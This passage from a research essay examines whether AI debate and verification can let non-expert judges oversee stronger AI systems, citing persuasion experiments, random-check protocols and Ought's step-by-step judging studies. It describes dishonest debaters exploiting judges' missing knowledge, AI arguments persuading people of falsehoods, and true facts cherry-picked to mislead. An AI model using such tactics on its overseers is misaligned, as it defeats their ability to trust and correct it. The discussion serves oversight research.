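3. The judge reads Bob's number, looks up that gate's output and two inputs, and checks whether Bob is right.

Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, and the judge reads three more bits to check it, so the total for a circuit of about a million gates is 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE. They conclude that a question a million bits long takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is a little optimistic, since 20 is the minimum for a question in which every bit matters. If the judge's own procedure needed a circuit with as many gates as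 the square of the question's length, their bound would be 43 bits, which is still very few out of a million.

Debate query complexity measures how much the judge reads and leaves out what the judge must already know. The third step is easy only because everyone knows how the circuit is laid out and what each gate should do. "Rifampicin inhibits CYP2C9" is only 26 characters long, but to find out whether it is true, someone has to study the enzyme or trust a person who has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to count questions that call for human values and what happens when the debaters don't know how the judge works, and both problems arise when the judge is human.

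### The box that makes electricity for ever

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and a blogger called bhauth discussed online what happens when the judge lacks a concept, and not just a fact. bhauth imagines an inventor with a large box that supposedly produces electricity endlessly. You are debating the inventor in front of your boss, who thinks the box works. You object that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs something in, it runs, and your boss is convinced.

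Shah first points out that you could say the demonstration proves too little, since a box that makes some electricity may not make it for ever. He then divides your objection into claims:

- Nobody can create or destroy energy, only change its form.
- Electricity is a form of energy.
- The box does not contain an infinite source of energy.
- If all this is true, the box can't produce electricity for ever.

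The inventor has to dispute at least one of these. The debate then continues on only one disputed claim, and the boss can ignore the rest. If the inventor disputes the first, you can divide it again into smaller claims: physicists have tested the principle many times, the results strongly favour it, there is a scientific consensus, and there are theoretical reasons to expect it.

bhauth doubts that this ever gets down to something the boss can judge. A few experiments rule out all perpetual motion machines only for someone who already has concepts such as potential energy and entropy. Anyone else would have to test each kind of machine separately. And if the boss asks what energy is and nobody can explain it, what then?

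Shah answers that he doesn't need debate to work in that case. Debate that scales without limit depends on what he calls a universality assumption, which rules out concepts that the judge couldn't understand even with unlimited time and explanation. But he doesn't expect the gap between judges and debaters to be that wide, and he would try to keep it small by using each generation of aligned systems to help people judge the next. bhauth replies that gaps this wide already exist between people. Shah thinks arguments between people are a poor guide, because they are much shorter than the explanations he has in mind.

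Shah's division into claims saves the boss a lot of work, because three of the four claims may never come up. However, the inventor chooses what to dispute, and a dishonest inventor will choose the claim that the boss is least able to judge. When Shah supports conservation of energy by citing scientific consensus, the boss's warrant comes from the physicists' track record, as in Hardwig's account of expertise. That is a good warrant, but no such record exists for something that only the AI systems know. Shah thinks a larger debate could probably work without citing authorities, though he finds it harder to say what it would look like.

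Even a minor correction can confuse such a judge. For example, bhauth notes that the first claim isn't strictly right, because of Einstein's E = mc². This doesn't help the inventor, since a box contains a limited amount of mass to convert into energy, but a boss who has never heard of energy can't tell whether it helps.

The universality assumption is about what people could understand given enough time, so it doesn't answer bhauth's question. A real judge might have only an afternoon, and the debate has to end with a question the judge can answer correctly in that time. Even if anyone could eventually learn physics, some false claims might not lead to such a question. In another discussion, Shah considered a case where accepted physics is badly wrong and both debaters know it. He agreed that a short debate would then favour the debater who argued from the accepted theory.

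Keeping the gap between judges and debaters small is a more practical reply, but a more limited one. It would give warrant to judges who are only slightly behind the debaters. Somebody would still have to measure how far behind they can be, and neither Shah nor bhauth had measurements.

Shah's most promising answer to the missing concept, which gets less attention in the exchange, is cross-examination. Both debaters are copies of the same model, so you could put the question to a fresh copy of the inventor that doesn't know about the debate. If it says that perpetual motion machines are impossible, the boss can see the contradiction without understanding physics. bhauth objects that it is unclear how to count contradictions between sub-arguments that depend on one another, and that if an honest copy is available, the boss could ask it and skip the debate. Cross-examination also fails if the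 model gives the same false answer every time, but it can catch some lies that the judge could not have refuted.

### What the judge already believes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes the role of the judge's knowledge explicit in its sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The system is an AI company's internal research assistant, which its developers train by debate. To argue that the assistant's answers are mostly true, UK AISI compares it with an imaginary procedure, too large to run in practice, that would ask a simulated human judge about every path through the tree of arguments and counterarguments. UK AISI claims that training by debate produces nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

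The second claim depends on what UK AISI calls good human input, which means that the judges reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions they have to decide. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones will not. If all the judges thought that rifampicin inhibits CYP2C9 and nothing in the debate could change their minds, even the full tree would lead to a lower dose. The developers would also have to show that the model that simulates the judges doesn't add systematic errors. UK AISI suggests testing human judgement in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, but accepts that the results might not carry over to other fields. It expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

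The sketch lists two further ways that the full tree could fail. Some truths may be accessible only to someone who has seen many examples, which is the problem Barnes and Christiano raised about expertise. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims. For example, Alice could claim that patients need less warfarin when a second drug raises "activity", and that rifampicin raises "activity". One judge takes the word to mean the activity of warfarin and agrees with the first claim, while another takes it to mean the activity of the liver enzyme and agrees with the second. Both judges are right, so Argument B is accepted. Cross-examination would help, but the sketch's debate protocol doesn't include it.

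In the comments on the sketch, Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, worries that people easily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He compares this to building an AI system on debate but judging questions about physics by Newton's theory instead of human judgement. Although the theory works well for bridges, it works badly for satellite navigation, because it leaves out relativistic effects that make the clocks in orbit gain about 38 microseconds a day. A debater who knew about relativity would lose to one who denied it. Dai thinks such a system could be disastrous, especially if it has adversaries.

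Geoffrey Irving replies that the judges don't need the better theory if they know the limits of the old one, such as the speeds and distances at which people have tested Newton's laws. A debater could then win by arguing that a question lies outside those limits, and the system would give no answer. Irving calls this a capability cap. The AI systems have the better theory, but nobody can use it. He admits that this won't be enough if people need the better theory to succeed, for example in competition with other AI systems.

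This is a reasonable answer for physics, where speeds and distances mark roughly where the old theory stops working. Dai doubts that anybody can draw such a line in philosophy. For warfarin, the line is easy to draw but excludes too much. A layperson who recognizes that they know no pharmacology should decline to judge between Arguments A and B. That protects them from accepting Argument B, but it gives them no warrant for Argument A.

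Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human judges, doubts that even ideal judges would be enough. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he discusses the argument that if debate makes a model truthful, people can ask the model what the right thing to do is. He calls this a motte and bailey, meaning that people defend a modest claim and then treat it as a much bolder one. The modest claim is that oversight will reach any conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. It doesn't follow that oversight will give true answers about what people should want.

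Michael describes two gaps. People don't always say what they want, and an overseer hears only what they say. People may also be wrong about what they want, and no ideal version of them is available to ask. The same problem arises with warfarin, because the right dose is a compromise between the risks of bleeding and clots, and two patients with the same test results might reasonably weigh those risks differently. Bob can't tell which objections matter to a patient unless he knows what the patient cares about. So a debate that settles what rifampicin does to warfarin may still leave open what this patient should do about it.

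### Accepting a claim after random checks

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, are also sceptical of debate, because it needs two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They ask what a judge can do with only one system. Computer scientists have known for decades that a single powerful prover can convince a weak verifier of any true statement in PSPACE and will almost certainly fail to convince it of a false one. But these interactive proofs need an exact mathematical definition of the computation, and nobody can give one for human judgement, which computer scientists model as an oracle, a black box that answers questions.

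Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no single-prover method works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their methods to cases where the oracle is a low-degree polynomial or the computation is robust, which means that a small share of wrong answers would not change the result. For example, if the verdict on a long contract stays the same when up to 1% of the judgements about its passages are wrong, their most efficient method for robust computations needs on the order of 100 human judgements, however long the contract is. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust by asking several people. But the advice about rifampicin isn't robust, because it depends on one fact about one enzyme.

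In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc make the person the verifier. An AI system defends a claim, and the person accepts it only after it passes enough checks, each with a known chance of exposing a falsehood. Their example is the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, then picks one at random and checks it against the records. If the check shows that Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser rejects the claim whatever the system says.

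The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. If a false claim would pass a check with probability at most q, each pass multiplies the score by 1/q. To keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below 5%, the organiser waits until the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. The 5% limit holds even if the system adapts its answers to earlier questions.

How many checks this takes depends on how many requirements a false schedule violates. If it violates 10 of 50 requirements, a random check misses the problem with probability 0.8, and 14 checks all miss it with probability 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. If it violates only one, each check misses it with probability 0.98, and it takes 149 checks to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5%. The table also gives the figures for an organiser who never draws the same requirement twice.

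| Violated requirements out of 50 | Checks needed if draws can repeat | Checks needed if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 22 |
| 1 | 149 | 48 |

The organiser doesn't know how many requirements a false schedule violates, so they should plan for the last row. Checking all 50 requirements once would take less work. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, that schedule must pass 332 checks to be accepted.

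Random checks work much better when a single error would show up in many of the possible checks. Suppose an AI system claims that multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, gives a third. The verifier can multiply both sides of that equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. If even one number in the claimed product is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time, so five checks, each with a new random list, will miss the error at most about 3% of the time.

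Unstated background knowledge usually has neither advantage. The organiser can write a complete list of requirements because the claim is about a fixed schedule and fixed records. For Argument A, a complete list would have to include every exception, and nobody has such a list. A layperson who draws at random from the stated premises will never draw the fact that the clinic already allowed for the fluconazole. If that omission is the only flaw, a false claim passes with probability 1, so each pass multiplies the score by 1 and no number of passes will change it.

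Adding the right question to the list may not help either, because the person also has to be able to answer it. If the person carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

> 1 − c(1 − q)

A perfect question has q = 0 only for someone who can answer it. For a layperson who doesn't know what CYP2C9 does, the only safe value for c may be zero, and then the formula gives 1 again. A drug label would raise c considerably, but the check would show only that the claim agrees with the label. Zhang and colleagues say that checking a source doesn't establish that the source is correct, and that people who use the method have to justify these probabilities themselves. They have not yet tested the method with human verifiers.

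Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model questioned the first, but without random checks or a running score. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to graduate-level science questions against the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Counting only cases where Sonnet never changed its answer, Haiku accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues think Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the difficult claims, and so questioned only what it partly understood. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, did better on the same exam. Gemini accepted 73% of the right answers, but also 37% of the wrong ones.

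## The view that a persuasive argument from a stronger system is weak evidence

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted Sonnet's wrong answers more often than its right ones, so Haiku's acceptance was no reason to believe an answer. Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that people will be in a similar position once AI systems are far more persuasive than humans.

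### Deller's argument

Deller's reasoning, which McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, lays out in a commentary, goes like this:

1. AI systems will become far more persuasive than people, within our lifetimes.
2. They probably won't be reliably truthful. Developers can train a system to persuade, because people can tell when an argument has persuaded them. To train it for truth, somebody has to know whether its conclusions are true, and on more and more questions nobody will.
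3. Such systems will produce persuasive arguments for any conclusion, including many "infelicitous" ones. This is Deller's word for arguments that have a false conclusion or give no good reason to believe it.
4. A large share of the persuasive arguments that people come across will then be infelicitous, so an argument's persuasiveness will no longer indicate that it is good.
5. Someone who believes a claim because such an argument convinced them will therefore lack warrant for it, and won't know it even if it is true.

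The last step relies on an undercutting defeater. The reader still has the evidence that they found the case convincing, but it now gives little support to the conclusion. The reader has learned nothing about rifampicin, and Argument B's conclusion may even be true for this patient.

Deller distinguishes this from the old sceptical argument that we might be wrong about everything. He thinks persuasiveness is weaker evidence when a large proportion of persuasive arguments are bad, not merely when such arguments are possible. He compares arguments to diamonds, which jewellers used to identify by how well they conduct heat. Moissanite passes the same test, but this didn't matter until manufacturers began to mass-produce it in the 1990s.

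For example, suppose a reader has found 100 arguments convincing, all by human authors, and 80 of them are good. AI systems then add 900 equally convincing arguments, half of which are good. Now only 530 of the 1,000 are good. The original 80 are still good, but a reader who judges only by what convinces them and can't tell who wrote what can no longer pick them out.

### How much being convinced is worth

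Bayes' rule gives the value of a single argument:

> odds after being convinced = odds before × P(convinced | claim true) / P(convinced | claim false)

The table applies the rule to a claim that the reader initially gives a 50% chance of being true. The figures in the first three rows are invented. The last two rows use the acceptance rates that Zhang and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam.

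| Who is judging what | Convinced when the claim is true | Convinced when it is false | Ratio | Probability after being convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson, fairly persuasive system | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Layperson, extremely persuasive system | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Pharmacist, fairly persuasive system | 90% | 2% | 45 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5 | 73% | 37% | 2.0 | 66% |
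| Claude Haiku 4.5, questioning Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 | 44% |

The extremely persuasive system argues convincingly for more of the true claims than the fairly persuasive one does. But a layperson learns almost nothing from being convinced by it, because it would have convinced them of nearly anything. If it failed to convince them, the probability that the claim is true would fall from 50% to 17%, but at these rates it fails only 3% of the time.

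The ratio depends on the reader as much as on the system. A pharmacist can spot most false claims about warfarin, so if a pharmacist finds an argument about it convincing, that is good evidence for its conclusion. The rule in this form covers only the reader's impression of the argument. A layperson who reads Argument B and looks up rifampicin on the drug label has a second piece of evidence, which is as reliable as the label, regardless of how persuasive the system is. The same goes for a proof that Lean's kernel has accepted.

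### When an equally able system argues the other side

Suppose a second, equally persuasive system argues for the opposite answer. A judge who assessed each case on its own, at the rates of 99% and 95%, would find both convincing about 94% of the time and would have to guess. Counting the guesses, the judge would be right in about 52% of debates, so hearing both sides separately adds very little.

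Proponents of debate expect more than this because the debaters answer each other. Bob can point out that rifampicin is an inducer, and Alice then has to defend the false premise. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the true side wins. At even prior odds, if the true side wins 80% of debates, the winner's claim has an 80% chance of being true, even if either debater alone could have persuaded the judge of anything. If the true side wins half the time, the result is not evidence for either side. Even with the 80% rate, a judge who gave a claim a 10% chance before the debate should raise that only to 31% if its side wins.

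Deller's premises don't determine this number. Greater persuasive power could help a liar and the liar's opponent equally, or help one more than the other, and only experiments with judges can show which. One warning comes from *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, in which three AI models diagnosed plants from photographs and could revise their verdicts after reading one another's reasoning. Grok-4.20 led Qwen-VL to change its verdict 324 times, although Grok was among the least accurate of the three and revised its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases. However, the models were not equally able, so this differs considerably from the contest that debate's proponents have in mind.

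### How persuasive AI systems are now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for Deller's first premise. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for the stance, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

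The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Many of them later returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows the change in agreement, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from conversations in the same experiment.

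| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

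The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

The experiments did not measure whether participants' views became more accurate. The stances were policy positions with no agreed right answer, and all the persuaders argued in favour of them. The results therefore can't provide the two percentages needed for Bayes' rule, and a large effect on attitudes is compatible with either of the first two rows of the earlier table.

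However, Hackenburg and colleagues did check the accuracy of individual claims, and their findings support Deller. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims. Thirteen averages is a small sample, and the groups differed in other ways, but none of these results suggests that participants were filtering out false claims.

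Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had models argue about claims such as the moon landing being fake. As the title suggests, models can talk people into such beliefs, and earlier experiments had found that they can also talk people out of them. In a randomised trial described in MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. If that held in general, the ratio in Bayes' rule would be below 1, and being convinced by an AI-generated argument would be a reason to distrust it. One trial can't show that it does, but it counts against assuming that the truth is naturally more persuasive.

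### Does AI add much to mass persuasion?

The sceptical position is that AI adds little to advertising, propaganda and other forms of mass persuasion. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, describes this position without fully endorsing it, and says he knew of nobody who had defended it in print. Its main support is that persuasion is hard. Political campaigns usually have small effects or none. People are also "epistemically vigilant", meaning they look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. There may be a limit to how persuadable people are, however good the technology.

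McKenna relied on earlier studies in which AI was roughly as persuasive as people. Newer experiments have found it more persuasive in text conversations, at least when participants were paid and didn't know the human persuaders. But the sceptic can reply that the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Few people outside an experiment will spend 14 minutes, the median length of a conversation about policy, talking to a chatbot designed to change their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves note that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

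This is more reassuring for elections than for oversight. If a judge accepts a false argument, the damage is done as soon as the developer uses the verdict as a reward or the doctor writes the prescription, and it doesn't help if the judge has second thoughts later. Most people also have some prior opinion about public policy, but a layperson has none about CYP2C9. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4).

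McKenna accepts much of the sceptic's case but still thinks that AI-generated arguments can defeat our warrant. He worries about their quantity. The 900 extra arguments in the earlier example only had to be as convincing as the human ones. AI systems can already produce convincing arguments on every side of a question at almost no cost, far more than anyone could examine, so he sees no need to predict that these systems will become super-persuasive.

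Even when a judge in a debate reads only a few arguments, a system can be more persuasive if it writes many drafts and chooses which to send. Suppose each draft of an argument for a false claim has an independent 5% chance of convincing a particular judge. The probability that at least one of 60 drafts would convince the judge is then 95%, and a system that could predict the judge's reactions would send that one. Training a model on judges' verdicts can teach it to make such predictions.

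### True statements chosen for their effect

An argument can persuade readers of a false claim using only true sentences. Suppose a trial shows a benefit 70% of the time if the drug works and 30% of the time if it doesn't, and researchers have run 20 trials of a new drug. An AI system accurately describes to a reader three of the trials that showed a benefit.

If the system took the first three trials at random, they are strong evidence. They multiply the odds that the drug works by (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7, which raises a reader's probability that it works from 50% to 93%. But if the system searched all 20 trials for three good ones, it would almost always find them, since even a useless drug has a 96% chance of showing a benefit in at least three. The reader should then move only from 50% to 51%, as with the system that could make nearly anything convincing. Here, though, every statement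 is true, so checking the three trials won't reveal the problem.

*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* models how a listener might allow for this. A speaker chooses a statement u according to its value:

> U(u) = U_epi(u; w) + β × U_pers(u; w*)

The first term is high when the statement leads the listener to the true state of affairs, w. The second is high when the statement leads the listener to w*, which is whatever the speaker wants them to believe. β is the strength of the speaker's motive to persuade, and is zero for a neutral adviser. A listener who suspects that β is large should expect to hear the speaker's best evidence, and may reasonably take weak evidence for a claim as a sign that it is false. If the system in the example is trying to sell the drug and can find only two good trials out of 20, the drug probably doesn't work. But to make this inference, the listener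 needs to know what stronger evidence would look like, and a layperson often doesn't.

Debate should help here, because an opponent can report the trials that the first system left out. The judge may then hear about three successes from one side and three failures from the other, which isn't much use either. But a debater can also give the overall count, such as 14 failures in 20 trials, and the judge can check it against a trial register.

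Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can still choose which true statements to present and how to frame them. In defending Argument A, for instance, a system could describe a dozen cases of severe bleeding on warfarin and none of the strokes that the drug prevents. The patient would correctly conclude that the dose should be lowered, but might also decide to stop taking warfarin. The LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that much AI persuasion may work like this, by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, though it acknowledges that it does not argue for this very strongly.

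### Learning from honest experts

If a ratio close to 1 were always enough to defeat warrant, people also couldn't learn anything from an articulate expert in another field. A good pharmacist could probably talk a layperson into Argument B, and the layperson would find the pharmacist's case convincing whether or not it was true. The ratio for the pharmacist may therefore be as close to 1 as it is for the extremely persuasive system.

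McKenna raises a version of this objection. Intellectuals argue persuasively for incompatible conclusions, so many of their arguments must be bad, but few people would infer that nobody can learn from intellectuals. He thinks Deller's best reply is that persuasive human arguments are scarce because they take effort to produce. Scarcity is probably not enough. If half of the persuasive arguments on a subject are bad, a reader who goes by persuasiveness will be wrong half the time, whether there are ten such arguments or ten million. Scarcity does help in another way, because readers can examine ten arguments properly and ask other people about them.

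A better reply is that pharmacists don't choose their conclusions at random. Suppose that 95% of a pharmacist's recommendations are right. A layperson who knows this can be 95% confident before hearing any reasons. If the reasons then convince them, and the ratio is 1.04, their confidence rises to 95.2%. If the same argument came from a system whose side had been chosen by a coin toss, they would be only 51% confident. Deller's argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise, that the systems won't be reliably truthful. Persuasive power does little harm to the readers of a source that argues only for what is true. On this account the layperson can still learn from the pharmacist, but nearly all of the warrant comes from the pharmacist's record rather than from the layperson's own sense that the argument is good.

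McKenna reaches a similar conclusion from the reader's perspective. He thinks it isn't irrational to change your mind because a chatbot gave good reasons. When readers can't check the facts in an argument, they have to judge the credibility of its source, and he thinks they would need reason to believe that AI systems are much less reliable than people to treat the two differently. A comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares AIs to technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. Politicians know this, so they discount the advice but don't ignore it.

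However, discounting persuasive arguments can lead people to reject good ones. Deller argues that vigilance won't protect people, because it will either let persuasive AI-generated arguments through or become so extreme that people reject the good ones too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* gives some support to the second possibility. It reports an experiment on economic misconceptions in which ChatGPT, instructed not to fabricate evidence, tried to persuade people of the consensus view among academic economists. People who perceived the model as politically biased were harder to persuade, so their vigilance made them less likely to accept a view that was probably right.

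Rejecting AI-generated arguments altogether would also mean losing some useful corrections. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* finds that the conversations reduced these beliefs whether or not participants thought they were talking to a human expert, and attributes the effect to the facts and evidence the AI provided. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, approves of this kind of persuasion and notes that an earlier study by Hackenburg's group found facts and evidence to be the most effective strategy. These findings are less reassuring because readers can't tell the facts from inaccurate claims that sound just like them.

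A reader who doesn't know whether a system's arguments are aimed at the truth can at least test how easily it convinces them. McKenna observes that chatbots will usually argue for either side of a question on request. A pharmacist, by contrast, would probably refuse to argue for the wrong dose. A layperson who found Argument B convincing could ask the chatbot for the best case for raising the dose. If that is equally convincing, their first impression was very weak evidence, and they should look at the drug label or ask somebody who knows.

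## Can someone without the background knowledge judge a single step?

A layperson who has nobody to ask can still try to check an argument one step at a time. Formal checking and debate both depend on this because each leaves someone to judge a single premise or disputed point. If people without the background knowledge can't make such judgements, support for the conclusion has to come from outside the text, from an expert's knowledge or a source's record.

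### Film reviews in pieces

William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested this on people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An "expert", meaning someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it and had to be at least 90% sure whether it was true or false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. Another expert chose quotations that counted against each step.

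The judges saw one step at a time, without the review or the rest of the argument. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted an argument only if all its steps passed.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgements of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claims had no idea which were true. Their median estimate was 50% for the true claims and for the false ones. Judges who saw the subclaims and quotations did better, but how much better depended on how Ought combined the estimates for each step:

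| Estimate that counts for a step | Step passes if it is above | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, close to the lowest | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted. Ought chose the settings in the top row after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with a precision above 0.8. The precision of 0.91 comes from 11 accepted claims, ten of them true. With a sample that small, the true precision could plausibly be from about 62% to 98%, even without allowing for the choice of settings. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

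Arguments that went straight from quotations to the main claim did nearly as well, with an accuracy of 0.65 at their own best settings. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that finer steps make an argument easier to check. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing what they read, including the false claims. This may be why relying on the most sceptical judge worked best.

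### Evidence that wasn't there

Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under one choice of settings. In eight, the judges hadn't noticed that evidence the claim needed was missing. Eight, mostly the same ones, also had steps that required the judge to weigh too much at once.

One of these claims was that Ebert was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. According to the subclaims, he emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. These subclaims resemble the claim, but none of them shows that he was glad because of the political statement. He actually welcomed the film's artistic treatment of history.

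The judges could have noticed this gap without reading the review, because it lies between the subclaims and the claim, and they had both in front of them. Their mistake was therefore not due to missing background knowledge. A solver would have flagged that the claim does not follow from the subclaims, but it would also have flagged most of the true claims, so a person has to decide which gaps matter. These judges often didn't notice the gap.

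The opponent could do little to help, because the rules allowed only quotations and Ebert had no reason to write that he wasn't talking about politics. Ought proposed letting opponents object in their own words but had not yet tried it.

AI judges make a similar mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes tests on ARC puzzles, in which a model has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer, depending on the models and the format, the judge adopted the rule the other model proposed and went through that model's worked examples. It never checked the rule against the new grid, although the puzzle contained everything it needed.

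### What the rest of the review would have changed

In three of the nine cases, the trouble was an ambiguous or figurative quotation, and here the judges really did need the rest of the review. Ought describes the pattern with two probabilities, where S is the false claim, q is a short quotation and t is the full text of the review:

> P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

For example, one claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". "Kids" and "brats" suggest teenagers, so a judge who sees only these quotations can reasonably think the claim is probably true. But Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, as other parts of his review make clear. For instance, he mentions that one of them is a college graduate.

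To lower a judge's confidence in the claim from 60% to 10%, the rest of the review has to reduce the odds from 1.5 to 0.11, a factor of 13.5. If each relevant passage divides the odds by only 1.5, the judge needs to see seven of them. But a rebuttal could be only 200 characters long, while a whole review might have 5,000. If two of the passages fit in the rebuttal, the judge ends up at 40%.

Argument A has the same defect when the patient is renewing a course of fluconazole.

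Missing context also led judges to reject true claims. They rejected 12 of the 24 true claims, six of them because the evidence was indirect. For example, a critic can convey that a film is good by describing its scenes for a whole paragraph, even if no single sentence would persuade someone who read only that sentence. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found a similar effect in AI judges that check whether an AI agent has passed the right values to a program. Judges of every type and size were less likely to accept a correct value when their input no longer included the earlier output it came from.

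These results favour the view that a list of premises leaves out much of the support. However, restricting opponents to quotations made step-by-step checking look worse than it might be, while other features of the experiment made it look better. Ought's own staff wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited short arguments. Film reviews are also easy material, because a judge who hasn't read the review still knows what a critic and a high school are. A layperson reading about CYP2C9 lacks the concepts as well as the text.

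### Debates about invented worlds

A 2026 experiment removed the judge's knowledge of the facts more thoroughly by using invented facts. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival. The right answer was that it strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt iron as a result, while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue.

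Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and it read only the debate. It could also ask an oracle a fixed number of factual questions. The oracle was another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which consulted the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

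| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few factual checks than with none. The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two causes.

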